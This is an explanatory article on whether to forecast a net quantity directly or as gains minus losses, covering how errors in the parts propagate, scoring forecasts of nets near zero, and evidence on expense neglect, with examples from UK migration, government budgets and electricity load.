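# Forecasting a Net Quantity: When to Estimate Gains and Losses Separately

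## Net quantities and two ways to forecast them

A net quantity is gains minus losses over the same period. A household's spare money is its income minus its expenses. A company's earnings are its revenue minus its costs, and a country's net migration is the number of people who move in minus the number who move out. In symbols, N = G − L, where N is the net and its parts, G and L, are the gross gains and gross losses. The net can be negative even though neither part can.

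The same net can come from small or large gains and losses. A market stall that sells £6,000 of goods and spends £1,000 earns £5,000, and so does a shop that sells £100,000 and spends £95,000. If sales then drop by 5 percent while costs stay the same, the stall still earns £4,700 and the shop earns nothing.

British net migration fell from nearly two-thirds of arrivals to about a tenth in a little over three years. The Office for National Statistics (2026), in *Long-term international migration, provisional*, counts people as migrants if they change country for 12 months or more, and subtracts departures from arrivals. Its figures for the year to March 2023 show 1,469,000 arrivals and a net of 944,000, which implies about 525,000 departures. For the year to June 2026, the provisional net was only 77,000, from 738,000 arrivals and 661,000 departures (Xinhua, *Britain's net migration falls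 to lowest level since 1997, excluding pandemic period*, 2026).

### Direct and split estimates

A forecaster can estimate a net quantity in two ways. A direct estimate is a single judgment of the net, made without stating the parts. A split estimate combines separate judgments of the parts by arithmetic. Researchers also call direct estimates holistic, global or aggregated, and split estimates decomposed or disaggregated.

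Suppose someone wants to forecast how much money they will have left over in December. They have about £400 left in a usual month, so their direct estimate is £400. To make a split estimate, they forecast £3,200 of income and £2,950 of expenses, including December's presents and car insurance, and subtract to get £250. Income turns out to be £3,150 and expenses £2,980, which leaves £170. The direct estimate was £230 too high and the split estimate was £80 too high. In the split estimate, income was £50 below the forecast and expenses were £30 above it, so the two errors added up to £80.

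One December isn't enough to show which method is better. If the insurer had sent its bill in January and expenses had come to £2,750, £400 would have been left. The direct estimate would have been exactly right and the split estimate £150 too low.

### Differences, sums and products

Splitting a quantity into parts is a general technique, and most of what researchers know about it concerns quantities other than nets. Tessier and Armstrong (2015), in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, illustrate it with two ways of forecasting a firm's sales. The forecaster can estimate the size of the market and the firm's share of it, then multiply, or estimate sales region by region, then add. To forecast a net by splitting it, the forecaster estimates gains and losses, then subtracts the losses from the gains.

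The same quantity may be split in more than one way. The Office for National Statistics also divides net migration by nationality. In the year to June 2026 it was minus 45,000 for people from the EU and a few associated countries, minus 137,000 for British nationals, and plus 258,000 for everyone else. These add up to 77,000, allowing for rounding. Each of the three figures is itself a net quantity, arrivals minus departures.

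Writers use the word "decomposition" in different ways. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reserve it for products and note that additive breakdowns are usually called "disaggregation" or "segmentation". Others use it for all of these. So a reader who sees a claim that decomposition improves forecasts has to check whether the forecasters were multiplying, adding or subtracting the parts.

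Studies of decomposition have usually had people multiply the estimated parts. MacGregor and Armstrong tested only products, as did the earlier studies they reanalyzed. *The Sum and Its Parts*, a study of demand forecasting, examines sums instead, comparing direct forecasts of a total with totals built up from lower-level forecasts. A result about products does not apply directly to a net, and in one respect it reverses.

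Products and nets differ in how errors that move together affect them. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that if both factors of a product are 20 percent too high, the answer is 44 percent too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. They therefore want parts whose errors offset each other, one too high when the other is too low. Suppose the shop's true revenue is 100 and its true costs are 95. If the forecaster puts both 20 percent too high, the net comes out as 120 − 114 = 6 instead of 5. If revenue is 20 percent too high and costs are 20 percent too low, the net comes out as 120 − 76 = 44. A forecaster estimating a net should therefore want errors in the same direction, the opposite of what MacGregor and Armstrong recommend for a product.

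The test for whether the parts are easy enough to estimate also needs rewording for a net, because the errors have to be compared in people, pounds or jobs. MacGregor and Armstrong ask that errors in the parts be smaller, in relative terms, than errors in the target. A later handbook chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, has a similar rule, which is to split only when the parts allow a more accurate or more confident estimate than the target does. Comparing relative errors is right for a product but can mislead badly for a net. If a forecaster can judge British arrivals to within 5 percent but the net only to within 30 percent, the arrivals look much easier to estimate. Yet 5 percent of 738,000 is about 37,000 people, and 30 percent of 77,000 is about 23,000. The arrivals alone bring in the larger error, and an error in departures might cancel some of it or add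 to it.

In the product experiments, splitting helped mainly when the target was a huge, unfamiliar number that people could rebuild from more manageable pieces. Splitting a positive net instead requires estimating the gains, which are always at least as large as the net. Someone may have a better sense of a household's monthly surplus than of everything it spends in a year.

### Four terms for describing errors

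Suppose five analysts forecast the earnings of a company that goes on to earn 5 million. Their forecasts are 5, 7, 8, 9 and 11 million, which average 8 million. Bias is the average signed error, estimate minus outcome, so here it is plus 3 million. *Error measures*, a forecasting textbook chapter, defines bias the same way. A forecast with an average error of zero is unbiased, and one with a positive average error is systematically too high.

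Random error is the scatter of forecasts around their own average. It is measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from that average and is 2 million for the five analysts. Averaging their forecasts removes much of the random error, but the average of 8 million is still 3 million too high, and adding five more analysts who overestimate for the same reason would not correct that.

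Error correlation, written ρ, applies only to split estimates. It measures how closely the errors in the two parts move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose an analyst's revenue forecast is off by 2 million in each of eight quarters, too high in four and too low in four, and the same is true of the cost forecast. If the two errors go in the same direction in six of the eight quarters, ρ is 0.5. The net forecast is exactly right in those six quarters and off by 4 million in the other two. If ρ were 1, every net forecast would be right even though every revenue and cost forecast was wrong.

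The gross-to-net ratio is gains plus losses, divided by the absolute value of the net, or (G + L) / |G − L|. For 6 − 1 it is 7/5, or 1.4. For 100 − 95 it is 195/5, or 39. British migration had a ratio of about 2 in the year to March 2023 and about 18 in the year to June 2026. If a forecaster overstates gains by 1 percent and understates losses by 1 percent, the percentage error in the net equals the ratio, so a ratio of 18 produces an error of 18 percent. The next section gives the full formulas, which include bias and correlation.

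### Scoring a forecast of a net

Percentage error, the usual score for comparing forecasting methods, is a poor fit for net quantities. It is the miss divided by the actual outcome, and forecasters like it because it has no units, so they can average it over many different quantities. But if a forecast of British net migration missed by 40,000 people, the error would have been 4 percent in the year to March 2023 and 52 percent in the year to June 2026. The forecaster would be equally skilled in both cases, and the percentage is higher in the second only because net migration was lower.

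The same miss produces a larger percentage error as the net outcome gets closer to zero. If the forecast is 10 and the outcome is 1, the percentage error is 900 percent. If the outcome is 0, the percentage error is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, found this problem in ordinary data, including monthly stock returns for Disney and monthly sales of a lubricant. Both series contain exact zeros, so many of the standard accuracy measures were infinite or undefined. Even a "symmetric" absolute percentage error, designed as a fix, could be negative.

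Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, make the more general point that the average percentage error suits only data with a meaningful zero. Zero sales means that nobody bought anything, but net migration can be zero when 700,000 people arrive and 700,000 leave.

This problem especially affects comparisons of direct and split estimates. Suppose a method has errors of 10 percent on each of nine nets and 900 percent on a tenth that was close to zero. Its average error is 99 percent, so whichever method happens to do better on the tenth net will have the lower average.

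Absolute error, the size of the miss in the original units, avoids these problems. A miss of 40,000 people counts the same whatever the net was that year. But when someone pools errors across nets of very different sizes, the largest nets dominate the result. Armstrong and Collopy cite a reexamination of a well-known forecasting competition in which five of 1,001 data series dominated the rankings by root mean squared error, another measure that keeps the original units. Hyndman and Koehler propose dividing the miss by the average miss of a naive forecast, which repeats the last known value. If the naive forecast misses a country's net migration by 100,000 on average, a miss of 40,000 scores 0.4. A score below 1 means the miss was smaller than the naive forecast's average miss.

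Sometimes the main question is whether the net will be positive or negative. UnHerd (2026), a British opinion site, ran a piece arguing that UK net migration would fall sharply in 2026 and could turn negative. The natural forecast there is a probability, such as a 20 percent chance of a negative net. Once the result is in, the scorer can square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A 20 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does, and lower is better. This score works as well for a net near zero as for any other, but it ignores the size of the net, so a forecaster who cares about size will also want the absolute error.

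Any of these scores can change, because the outcome itself may be revised. The Office for National Statistics treats its migration estimates as provisional for a year. Its first net figure for the year to June 2025 was 204,000, which it revised to 219,000 in May 2026 and back to 204,000 in November 2026. A forecast of 210,000 was therefore too low by the May figure and too high by the November one. It helps to choose in advance which release the forecast will be scored against.

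### Two intuitions about splitting

Estimating gains and losses separately makes it harder to overlook one side. A person asked only for the net might think of a pay rise and forget the rent. Splitting also lets the forecaster use different evidence for each part, and MacGregor and Armstrong add that the parts can go to different experts. In migration, for example, arrivals depend heavily on this year's visa rules, while departures depend on who came in earlier years. Of the 278,000 people from outside the EU group who left Britain in 2025, 159,000 had originally come on study visas. Someone forecasting departures separately has a reason to look up how many students arrived a few years ago, which someone forecasting only the net may never think to do.

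The opposing intuition is that splitting gives the forecaster two numbers to get wrong instead of one. British statisticians, for example, revised net migration up from 204,000 to 219,000 because, according to UnHerd, earlier estimates had overstated emigration among holders of family visas. The difference of 15,000 people is only about 2 percent of a year's departures, but it is 7 percent of the net. These statisticians were measuring the past with government records, whereas a forecaster has to guess at the future.

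A direct estimate can also use the net's own history, which already reflects any link between the two parts. A shop's costs tend to rise with its sales, and an owner who knows that about 5 percent of sales is left over each year has accounted for that link without modelling it. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that many proposals for splitting rested on an "act of faith" that smaller judgments must be better. They also found that few researchers had tested split forecasts against a control group that forecast the whole. Splitting can even reduce accuracy, they noted, when the separate judgments are less familiar than the single one or when there are so many that people tire.

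Both intuitions can be true of the same forecast. Estimating gains and losses separately can reduce the bias from neglecting one side, but the extra estimate adds random error. The better method depends on which effect is larger for the people and quantity involved, and on how many people are forecasting. A lone forecaster is left with all of the added random error, while a large group can average much of it away, as long as its members do not all make the same mistakes.

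## How errors in gains and losses carry into the net

Whether estimating gains and losses separately reduces error depends on how their errors combine when the forecaster subtracts losses from gains. The same algebra applies to any net quantity.

### Error, bias and random error

Write the forecast of gains as the true gains plus an error, G + eG, and the forecast of losses as L + eL. Subtracting one from the other gives

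(G + eG) − (L + eL) = N + (eG − eL)

so the net's error is the gain error minus the loss error. In the December budget, it was 50 − (−30), or £80.

Bias is the average error over many forecasts. If gains have bias bG and losses have bias bL, the net has bias bG − bL. An analyst who on average overestimates revenue by 3 million and costs by 2 million overestimates earnings by 1 million on average.

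Random error takes one more step. Let dG and dL be the distances of one forecast's two errors from their own averages. The net's error is then dG − dL away from its average, and the square of that distance is

(dG − dL)² = dG² + dL² − 2dGdL

Now average each term over many forecasts. The average of dG² is the variance of the gain errors, σG², which is the square of their standard deviation, and the average of dL² is σL². The average of dGdL is called the covariance. It is positive when the two errors tend to fall on the same side of their averages, and it equals ρσGσL. The variance of the net is therefore

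σN² = σG² + σL² − 2ρσGσL

We can check the formula against the analyst's eight quarterly forecasts. Revenue and cost forecasts were each off by 2 million, and ρ was 0.5, so the formula gives an average squared miss of 4 + 4 − 2 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 4. Six of the net forecasts were exactly right and two were off by 4 million, so the actual average squared miss was also 32/8 = 4.

The same formula applies when scientists subtract one measurement from another. *Data Reduction and Error Analysis in the Physical Sciences* (Bevington and Robinson, 1992) gives it for x = au ± bv, which is a net when a and b are 1 and the sign is minus. The US standards institute, NIST, gives a more general rule in its *Law of Propagation of Uncertainty*, which weights each input's uncertainty by how much the result changes when that input rises by one unit. For a net, the weight is +1 on gains and −1 on losses. The variances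 add because each weight squared is +1, and the correlation term has a minus sign because the product of the weights is −1.

The general rule is exact for a difference because a difference is a linear function. Harry Ku showed that the rule is exact for all linear functions in *Notes on the Use of Propagation of Error Formulas*, written in 1965 for the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). For curved functions, such as exponentials, it is only an approximation. The formula also doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve.

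### The same errors in the parts, very different errors in the net

Suppose a forecaster has no bias and a random error of 10 percent on both gains and losses, and the two errors are unrelated. If gains are 170 and losses are 92, the net is 78, σG is 17 and σL is 9.2. The variance of the error in the net is 289 + 84.64 = 373.64, so its standard deviation is 19.3, or 25 percent of the net. If gains are 100 and losses are 95, the net is 5, σG is 10 and σL is 9.5. The variance is then 190.25 and the standard deviation is 13.8, or 276 percent of the net.

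The table gives the standard deviation of each net forecast for several correlations, with the percentage of the true net in brackets.

| Error correlation ρ | 170 − 92 = 78 | 100 − 95 = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26.2 (34%) | 19.5 (390%) |
| 0 | 19.3 (25%) | 13.8 (276%) |
| 0.5 | 14.7 (19%) | 9.8 (195%) |
| 0.8 | 11.1 (14%) | 6.2 (124%) |
| 0.95 | 8.7 (11%) | 3.1 (62%) |
| 1 | 7.8 (10%) | 0.5 (10%) |

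Errors of 10 percent in both gains and losses produce a 10 percent error in the net only when ρ is 1. When ρ is −1, the percentage error in the net is 10 percent times the gross-to-net ratio, which is about 3.4 for the first net and 39 for the second. When the errors are unrelated, the error in the net is roughly 10 percent times the ratio, divided by 1.4. By that rule, a forecaster who wanted the net of 5 to within 20 percent would need to estimate gains and losses each to within about 0.7 percent.

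Errors this large can also give the forecast the wrong sign. If the errors are normally distributed, a forecast of the second net comes out negative about 36 percent of the time when ρ is 0 and about 21 percent of the time when ρ is 0.8.

For British migration, unrelated random errors of 5 percent in both arrivals and departures would have produced a typical error in the net of about 78,000 people, or 8 percent of the net, in the year to March 2023, and about 50,000 people, or 64 percent, in the year to June 2026.

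### Bias in the same or opposite directions

If the forecaster overestimates both parts of the second net by 10 percent, the estimate is 110 − 104.5 = 5.5, which is also 10 percent too high. When both parts have the same percentage error, the net has that percentage error too, whatever its gross-to-net ratio. If both parts are too high by the same amount, rather than the same percentage, the errors cancel completely.

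If the forecaster overestimates the gains by 10 percent and underestimates the losses by 10 percent, the estimate is 110 − 85.5 = 24.5, nearly five times the true net of 5. With the opposite errors it is 90 − 104.5 = −14.5, a substantial loss instead of a small profit. The first net is much less sensitive. Overestimating its gains and underestimating its losses by 10 percent gives 104.2 instead of 78, which is 34 percent too high.

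Improving the forecast of one part can make the net worse. In the forecast of 110 − 104.5 = 5.5, a reviewer might notice that costs are too high and correct them to the true value of 95, but leave revenue at 110. The net would then be 15, three times its true value. The original net was nearly right because the errors in revenue and costs offset each other.

Forecasters often suspect a bias without knowing its direction. Ku recommends that they add the largest plausible bias in each part, ignoring signs. If each part of the second net could be off by 10 percent either way, the net could be off by as much as 10 + 9.5 = 19.5. Some scientists instead add the squares and take the square root, which gives 13.8 here, but Ku points out that this presupposes some cancellation. Ku also says that anyone who knows the direction of an error should use that knowledge. Direction matters a great deal for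 a net, because in this example two biases of 10 percent put the estimate off by 0.5 if they have the same direction and by 19.5 if they have opposite directions.

### Correlated errors in sums, products and differences

Adding the two parts instead of subtracting them changes the sign of the correlation term, so the variance becomes σG² + σL² + 2ρσGσL. With parts of 100 and 95 and uncorrelated errors of 10 percent, the sum and the difference have the same standard deviation, 13.8. That is 7 percent of the sum (195) and 276 percent of the difference (5). If ρ rises to 0.8, the standard deviation rises to 18.5 for the sum and falls to 6.2 for the difference.

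Cox and van der Veen, in *Examples of evaluating measurement uncertainty*, describe a laboratory that calibrates two 10 kg weights against the same reference weight. If the reference is slightly off, both weights are off in the same direction. When all the uncertainty comes from the reference, the uncertainty in their combined mass is twice that of a single weight, compared with about 1.4 times if the errors were unrelated. In the difference between the two weights, however, the reference error would cancel entirely.

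Forecasts of French electricity demand show how much correlated errors can matter in a sum. *GraphToolbox* (2026) compares ways of forecasting demand in 12 regions and adding up the results. Over the year, one neural network was more accurate than XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, in every region. Yet its typical error for the whole country was 881 megawatts, against 804 for XGBoost, although the difference was not statistically significant. If regional errors had been unrelated, the national error would have been 458 megawatts for the neural network and 589 for XGBoost. The neural network's regional errors had an average correlation of 0.27, against 0.16 for XGBoost, so less of the error cancelled in the total.

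Errors combine in a product as they do in a sum, except that they combine as percentages. NIST's *Combining uncertainty components* gives the formula for unrelated errors, in which the squared percentage errors add. If two factors each have an error of 10 percent, their product has an error of about 14 percent when the errors are unrelated and about 19 percent when their correlation is 0.8. MacGregor and Armstrong's warning about correlated errors rests on this arithmetic, and it applies to products but not to nets.

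### Why errors move together or apart

Errors in the estimates of gains and losses move together when the forecaster bases both on the same wrong assumption. A hotel that expects 1,000 guests and gets 900 will probably have overestimated both its takings and its food bill. In Cox and van der Veen's simple model of shared errors, each of two estimates has an error made up of a common piece and a separate piece. The covariance of the estimates is then the variance of the common piece. Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the common piece, leaving only the separate ones.

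In most forecasts the shared error is a percentage, such as growth that is 3 points too high, rather than a fixed amount. It therefore doesn't cancel out of the net, but it shrinks in proportion to the net. In the example with a net of 5 and a correlation of 0.8, one way to get that correlation is for gains and losses to share an error of scale with a standard deviation of 8.9 percent, while each also has a separate error of 4.5 percent. The shared error contributes only about 0.45 to the net's standard deviation, and the separate errors contribute 6.2. The separate errors cause nearly all the error in the net, even though each is half as large as the shared one. Better forecasts of overall growth would hardly help, so the forecaster would need to know more about what makes gains and losses differ.

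Optimism raises the forecast of gains and lowers the forecast of losses, so it pushes their errors in opposite directions. If a forecaster is about equally optimistic every time, the two forecasts are biased in opposite directions but ρ is unaffected, since ρ measures only the scatter around the averages. If optimism varies from one forecast to the next, it lowers ρ and may make it negative. Experimenters have tested whether people's earnings forecasts have this pattern. Optimism is not the only possible cause of opposite errors. In a model of homes with solar panels, *A Dynamic Game Approach for Demand-Side Management* (2018) takes as its worst case a home that underestimates its electricity use and overestimates what its panels will generate.

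Government budgets show both patterns on a large scale. A budget deficit is spending minus revenue. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, puts UK public spending in 2024–25 at £1,291 billion and receipts at £1,139 billion, so the gross-to-net ratio was about 16.

For fiscal year 2023, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) underestimated outlays by $564 billion, or 9 percent, and overestimated revenues by $477 billion, or 11 percent. Both errors made the projected deficit too small, so they added up, and CBO (2023) reported that its projection of $1.0 trillion was $1.0 trillion too low. If CBO had instead underestimated revenues by $477 billion, the errors would have partly offset each other, and the deficit projection would have been off by only $87 billion.

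For 2025, CBO's errors went in the same direction and partly offset each other. It underestimated revenues by 6 percent and outlays by 2 percent (CBO 2026), and its deficit projection was too high by 0.7 percent of GDP, compared with a miss of 3.9 percent for 2023. Part of the remaining error came from customs duties, which bring in revenue without a matching rise in spending. Excluding customs duties, CBO underestimated revenues by 4 percent and missed the deficit by 0.3 percent of GDP.

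The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the government's official forecasts, has compared three of its projections for 2024–25 with the result. The figures below, from its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), show how much too low each projection was, in billions of pounds.

| Projection made in | Spending | Receipts | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 216 | 180 | 36 |
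| March 2023 | 101 | 35 | 66 |
| March 2024 | 64 | 0 | 65 |

The OBR's oldest projection had by far the largest errors for spending and receipts, but the smallest for borrowing. It was a scenario from early in the Covid pandemic and did not include the inflation that followed. Higher prices raised spending on benefits and debt interest, but they also raised wages and therefore tax receipts. The projections for spending and receipts were both about 16 percent too low for largely the same reason, so most of the error cancelled. The OBR could hardly have planned this, so it is not evidence that five-year projections are better than one-year ones.

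In the March 2024 projection, the errors in receipts and spending cancelled very little. Spending was higher than expected, partly because the government decided that autumn to increase departmental budgets. Inflation and wages, which affect both receipts and spending, added about £20 billion to receipts. But shortfalls that affected only receipts, including in income tax from the self-employed and corporation tax from small companies, reduced receipts by about the same amount.

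Sometimes the two parts have little in common and ρ is close to zero. Grid operators forecast net load, which is electricity demand minus what wind and solar farms generate, because other power stations have to supply the rest. In *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves*, Costilla-Enriquez, Ortega-Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured the correlations between errors in forecasts of demand, wind and solar, using synthetic data modelled on New York's grid. In every zone, the correlations were between −0.09 and 0.09. They attribute this to demand errors coming mainly from how people use electricity, while wind and solar errors come from the weather.

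A forecaster with no such data has to judge ρ. Cox and van der Veen note that leaving out the covariance amounts to assuming it is zero, which needs justification like any other assumption. They add that a correlation is easier to guess than a covariance because it must lie between −1 and 1, and that reasoning about the causes of error will often settle its sign. For example, if the forecasts of gains and losses both use the same growth forecast, ρ is probably positive.

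### The break-even test

To compare a split estimate with a direct one, the forecaster needs a single number that covers both bias and random error. The usual choice is the mean squared error, the average squared miss, which equals the bias squared plus the variance. The five analysts who forecast earnings of 5 million missed by 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6 million. Their squared misses average 13, which is the square of their bias of 3, or 9, plus their variance of 4.

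Let bD be the direct estimate's bias and σD its random error. Splitting wins when

(bG − bL)² + σG² + σL² − 2ρσGσL < bD² + σD²

Every quantity here has to be in the units of the net, such as people or pounds. The test uses squares, so it gives extra weight to large errors. Scoring forecasts by absolute error will usually lead to the same conclusion, but may not when the comparison is close.

If the gain and loss estimates have equal, uncorrelated random errors and none of the estimates is biased, estimating the two separately gives a more accurate net when the error in each is less than about 71 percent of the error in the direct estimate. If the gain and loss errors have a correlation of 0.5, each only has to be smaller than the direct estimate's error.

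Rearranging the test shows how much correlation a split needs:

ρ > [(bG − bL)² + σG² + σL² − bD² − σD²] / (2σGσL)

In the earlier example, the net is 78 and the parts have random errors of 17 and 9.2. If the forecaster's direct estimates have no bias and a random error of 15, or 19 percent of the net, the top of the fraction is 373.64 − 225 = 148.64 and the bottom is 2 × 17 × 9.2 = 312.8. Splitting is then more accurate if ρ is above 0.48. A forecaster who uses one growth assumption for both parts might well have a ρ that high, but one who gets the parts from unconnected sources probably wouldn't.

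Bias can change the required correlation. If the direct estimates are also 10 too high on average, the numerator falls by 100 and the required correlation drops from 0.48 to 0.16. If instead the separate estimates are optimistic, with gains 5 too high and losses 3 too low on average, the net is 8 too high and the required correlation rises to 0.68. If gains and losses are both 5 too high, the biases cancel and the required correlation stays at 0.48.

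Sometimes the correlation doesn't affect which estimate has the smaller random error. The split estimate of this net has a random error that ranges from 7.8 at a correlation of 1 to 26.2 at a correlation of −1. A direct estimate with an error of 7 is therefore better than the split at any correlation, and one with an error of 30 is worse.

The net of 5 is much harder to split successfully. Suppose the direct estimate has a random error of 4, or 80 percent of the net. Estimates of gains and losses with 10 percent errors match even this poor direct estimate only if their errors have a correlation of at least (190.25 − 16) / 190 = 0.92.

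A high gross-to-net ratio makes the percentage error of a split estimate large, but the direct estimate may also be poor when the net is small. The choice between them therefore depends on how the direct estimate's error compares with the errors in the gain and loss estimates. For example, a net that has stayed between 4 and 6 for ten years is easy to estimate directly, but one that has swung between −40 and 50 may not be, even if it is 5 this year.

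### How the number of forecasters changes the answer

The test so far applies to a single forecaster. Averaging several people's forecasts reduces random error but not bias, so it favors the method with less bias. Suppose direct estimates of a net of 78 have a bias of 10 and a random error of 11, while split estimates have no bias and a random error of 19.3. For one person, the mean squared error is 221 for the direct estimate and 374 for the split. Averaging the forecasts of three people whose random errors are independent lowers these to about 140 and 125, so the split estimate is more accurate.

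People who read the same news tend to make similar mistakes, which weakens this effect. Ku gives the variance of an average of n correlated errors as the variance of a single error times (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. Here r is the correlation between different people's errors, whereas ρ compares the gain and loss errors. If r is 0.3 for both methods, it takes eight people instead of three for the split to be more accurate.

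### A test on net electricity load

Forecasters with a long record of both kinds of estimate can compare the results directly instead of using the formula. *GraphToolbox* does this for French net load in 2019. For each of ten types of neural network, it compares a direct version, in which one model forecasts net load, with a split version, in which three models forecast demand, wind and solar, and the wind and solar forecasts are subtracted from demand. It scores both by root mean squared error, the square root of the quantity in the break-even test.

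Splitting the forecast reduced the error for all ten networks, by 211 megawatts on average. The best direct forecast had an error of 1,324 megawatts and the best split forecast 1,168. Errors ranged from 796 to 904 megawatts for demand, 786 to 853 for wind and 342 to 428 for solar. If these errors were uncorrelated, the net error would be the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 1,170 megawatts using the smallest error for each part and 1,315 using the largest. The actual net errors of the split forecasts ranged from 1,168 to 1,297, so the errors in the parts combined almost exactly as the formula predicts for correlations near zero.

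Splitting was therefore more accurate than forecasting the net directly, even without help from correlation, because each part was much easier to forecast than the net. The wind model's error was only about 60 percent of the best direct forecast's. The comparison favors splitting in one respect, because each split forecast used three models and three times the training. All the models were also given the actual weather for the forecast day, so real forecasts would have larger errors.

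Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion about net load. *KPF-AE-LSTM* (2022) cites two earlier studies which argued that forecasting it directly, with demand and solar variability combined in one model, can improve accuracy significantly. That paper concerns places with many rooftop solar panels behind the customer's electricity meter. Unless the panels have their own meter, the home's meter records only the net, so a forecaster who wants to forecast demand and solar separately has to estimate even past solar generation, which adds error to both parts. This may explain the disagreement, since the French data included separate measurements of past demand, wind and solar.

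## What people get wrong when they estimate a net directly

The break-even test requires a figure for the bias of direct estimates. The clearest evidence on the source of such a bias comes from forecasts of household spare money.

### Expense neglect

Berman, Tran and colleagues (2016), in *Expense Neglect in Forecasting Personal Finances*, asked people to forecast changes in their income, expenses and spare money. Participants generally expected both income and expenses to rise. Their forecasts of spare money gave much less weight to expenses than to income, even though an extra £100 of expenses lowers spare money by as much as an extra £100 of income raises it.

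The size of the effect comes from comparing the weights people give to income and expenses. The weight on income is how much their forecasts of spare money rise, on average, for each extra pound of income they expect, if their expected expenses stay the same. Suppose Anna and Ben both expect expenses to rise by £100, but Anna expects £200 more income and Ben expects £100 more. If Anna forecasts £80 more spare money than Ben does, the weight on income is 0.8. A regression estimates both weights across a whole sample. People who subtracted expected expenses from expected income would give income a weight of 1 and expenses a weight of −1.

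Berman and colleagues pooled all 27 studies they had run on the subject, with 8,418 participants in total. Participants gave changes in income 2.9 times as much weight as changes in expenses. Pooling every study guards against a common problem in psychology, where researchers publish only the studies that worked, but the 27 studies could still share a flaw because one team ran them all.

Suppose someone expects monthly income to rise by £300 and expenses by £250, which would leave £50 more spare money. If they count the income in full but the expenses at only 1/2.9 of their size, the £250 shrinks to £86 and they forecast about £214. The table applies the same rule to other cases, in pounds a month.

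| Income change | Expense change | By subtraction | With expenses weighted 1/2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +300 | +250 | +50 | +214 |
| +100 | +200 | −100 | +31 |
| +300 | 0 | +300 | +300 |
| 0 | −200 | +200 | +69 |

The forecast is off by about 66p for every £1 change in expenses. This error can turn a loss into an apparent gain, as in the second row. When expenses fall, the forecast is too low, so expense neglect differs from optimism, which would raise the forecast in every row.

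The amounts in the last column assume that income gets its full weight, which the studies' ratio of 2.9 doesn't establish. If the person gave income only half its weight and kept the ratio, the first forecast would be £107 instead of £214. The signs would stay the same, because at that ratio the forecast of spare money rises unless expenses go up more than 2.9 times as much as income.

John Lynch, one of Berman's co-authors, gave the Wall Street Journal a more concrete example (Wells 2015, *The Hidden Reasons People Spend Too Much*). A professional earns $48,000 in a small city, where a one-bedroom apartment costs $1,150 a month. She could earn $68,000 in New York, where the apartment would cost $3,000. She knows that New York is more expensive, but she still feels that she would be substantially better off. The extra rent comes to $22,200 a year, which is more than her $20,000 raise, even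 before tax. If she weighted the extra rent at 1/2.9, she would feel about $12,300 better off.

After ruling out several other explanations, Berman and colleagues concluded that expense neglect arises partly because people pay too little attention to their expected expenses compared with their expected income. This fits their finding that "tightwads", who are chronically attuned to costs, neglected expenses less than "spendthrifts", who are less attuned to them. Neglect was also stronger in forecasts of the distant future than of the near future, perhaps because bills that are due soon are harder to ignore.

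The same pattern appears in the Michigan Index of Consumer Sentiment, a survey measure that economists use as a leading indicator of the US economy. People's expected income changes predicted their answers to the index's questions, but their expected expense changes did not. A household that expects its bills to rise steeply may therefore still report being confident.

### Whether subtracting makes the forecast more accurate

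Berman and colleagues found that the change in spare money people predict differs from the change implied by their own forecasts of income and expenses. Calculating the change by subtraction would remove this inconsistency. It may also make the forecast more accurate, but that is an inference, because the ratio of 2.9 comes from comparing forecasts with other forecasts, not with what people later had left.

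When someone's direct estimate of a net disagrees with their estimates of its parts, the parts might be wrong. Someone who overestimates next year's bills but has a good sense of how much money they will have left would do worse by subtracting. But people usually underpredict their spending, even when researchers ask only about spending, as Howard, Hardisty and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding and Neutralizing the Expense Prediction Bias*. So if the income forecast is about right, subtracting probably gives too high a net, and a direct estimate that gives rising expenses too little weight is even higher.

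People may also not mean "income minus expenses" when they talk about spare money. Berman, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020), in *Passing the buck to the wealthier*, told 298 people about a couple with $42,000 a year after tax, $14,000 of rent and $16,000 of other expenses. In one version the couple put $10,000 of the remaining $12,000 into retirement savings and left $2,000 uncommitted. In the other they saved $2,000 for retirement and left $10,000 uncommitted. Participants rated the couple's spare money at 3.5 out of 7 in the first version and 4.2 in the second, although income minus expenses was the same.

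So some apparent expense neglect may come from how people define spare money. Someone who expects to spend £100 more on restaurants could fairly count that £100 as spare, since nobody is making them spend it. Their forecast of spare money would then give little weight to the extra expense without being mistaken. It would still be a bad forecast of their bank balance, which requires subtracting the extra expense.

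The 2020 paper also comes closest to checking whether people's estimates are accurate. In one study, 505 online participants imagined having a household income of $50,000 and rated from 1 to 11 how likely they would be to manage a one-off payment of $2,000 without borrowing, using a credit card or dipping into a retirement fund. Participants who earned less rated their chances higher. The pattern held when 1,002 other participants judged someone similar to themselves who earned $50,000. Across 15 studies with 7,163 participants, people's ratings of spare money at a given income had a correlation of −0.29 with their own income relative to that income. Berman and colleagues conclude that people overestimate how much spare money a higher income brings, since those who already earn it report having less.

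However, nobody followed these participants until they earned $50,000. Someone living on $30,000 probably has a cheaper home and smaller bills, and might really have plenty left over in the first few months at $50,000. Someone earning $90,000 may imagine paying their current mortgage out of $50,000. The gap between the groups therefore combines real differences in expenses with any misjudgment.

### Mistaking the net for the running total

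People also make errors when they are shown both the gains and the losses and asked about a total that builds up over time. Researchers call the total a stock and the gains and losses its flows. For example, the number of people in a shop is a stock, and the people entering and leaving are its flows.

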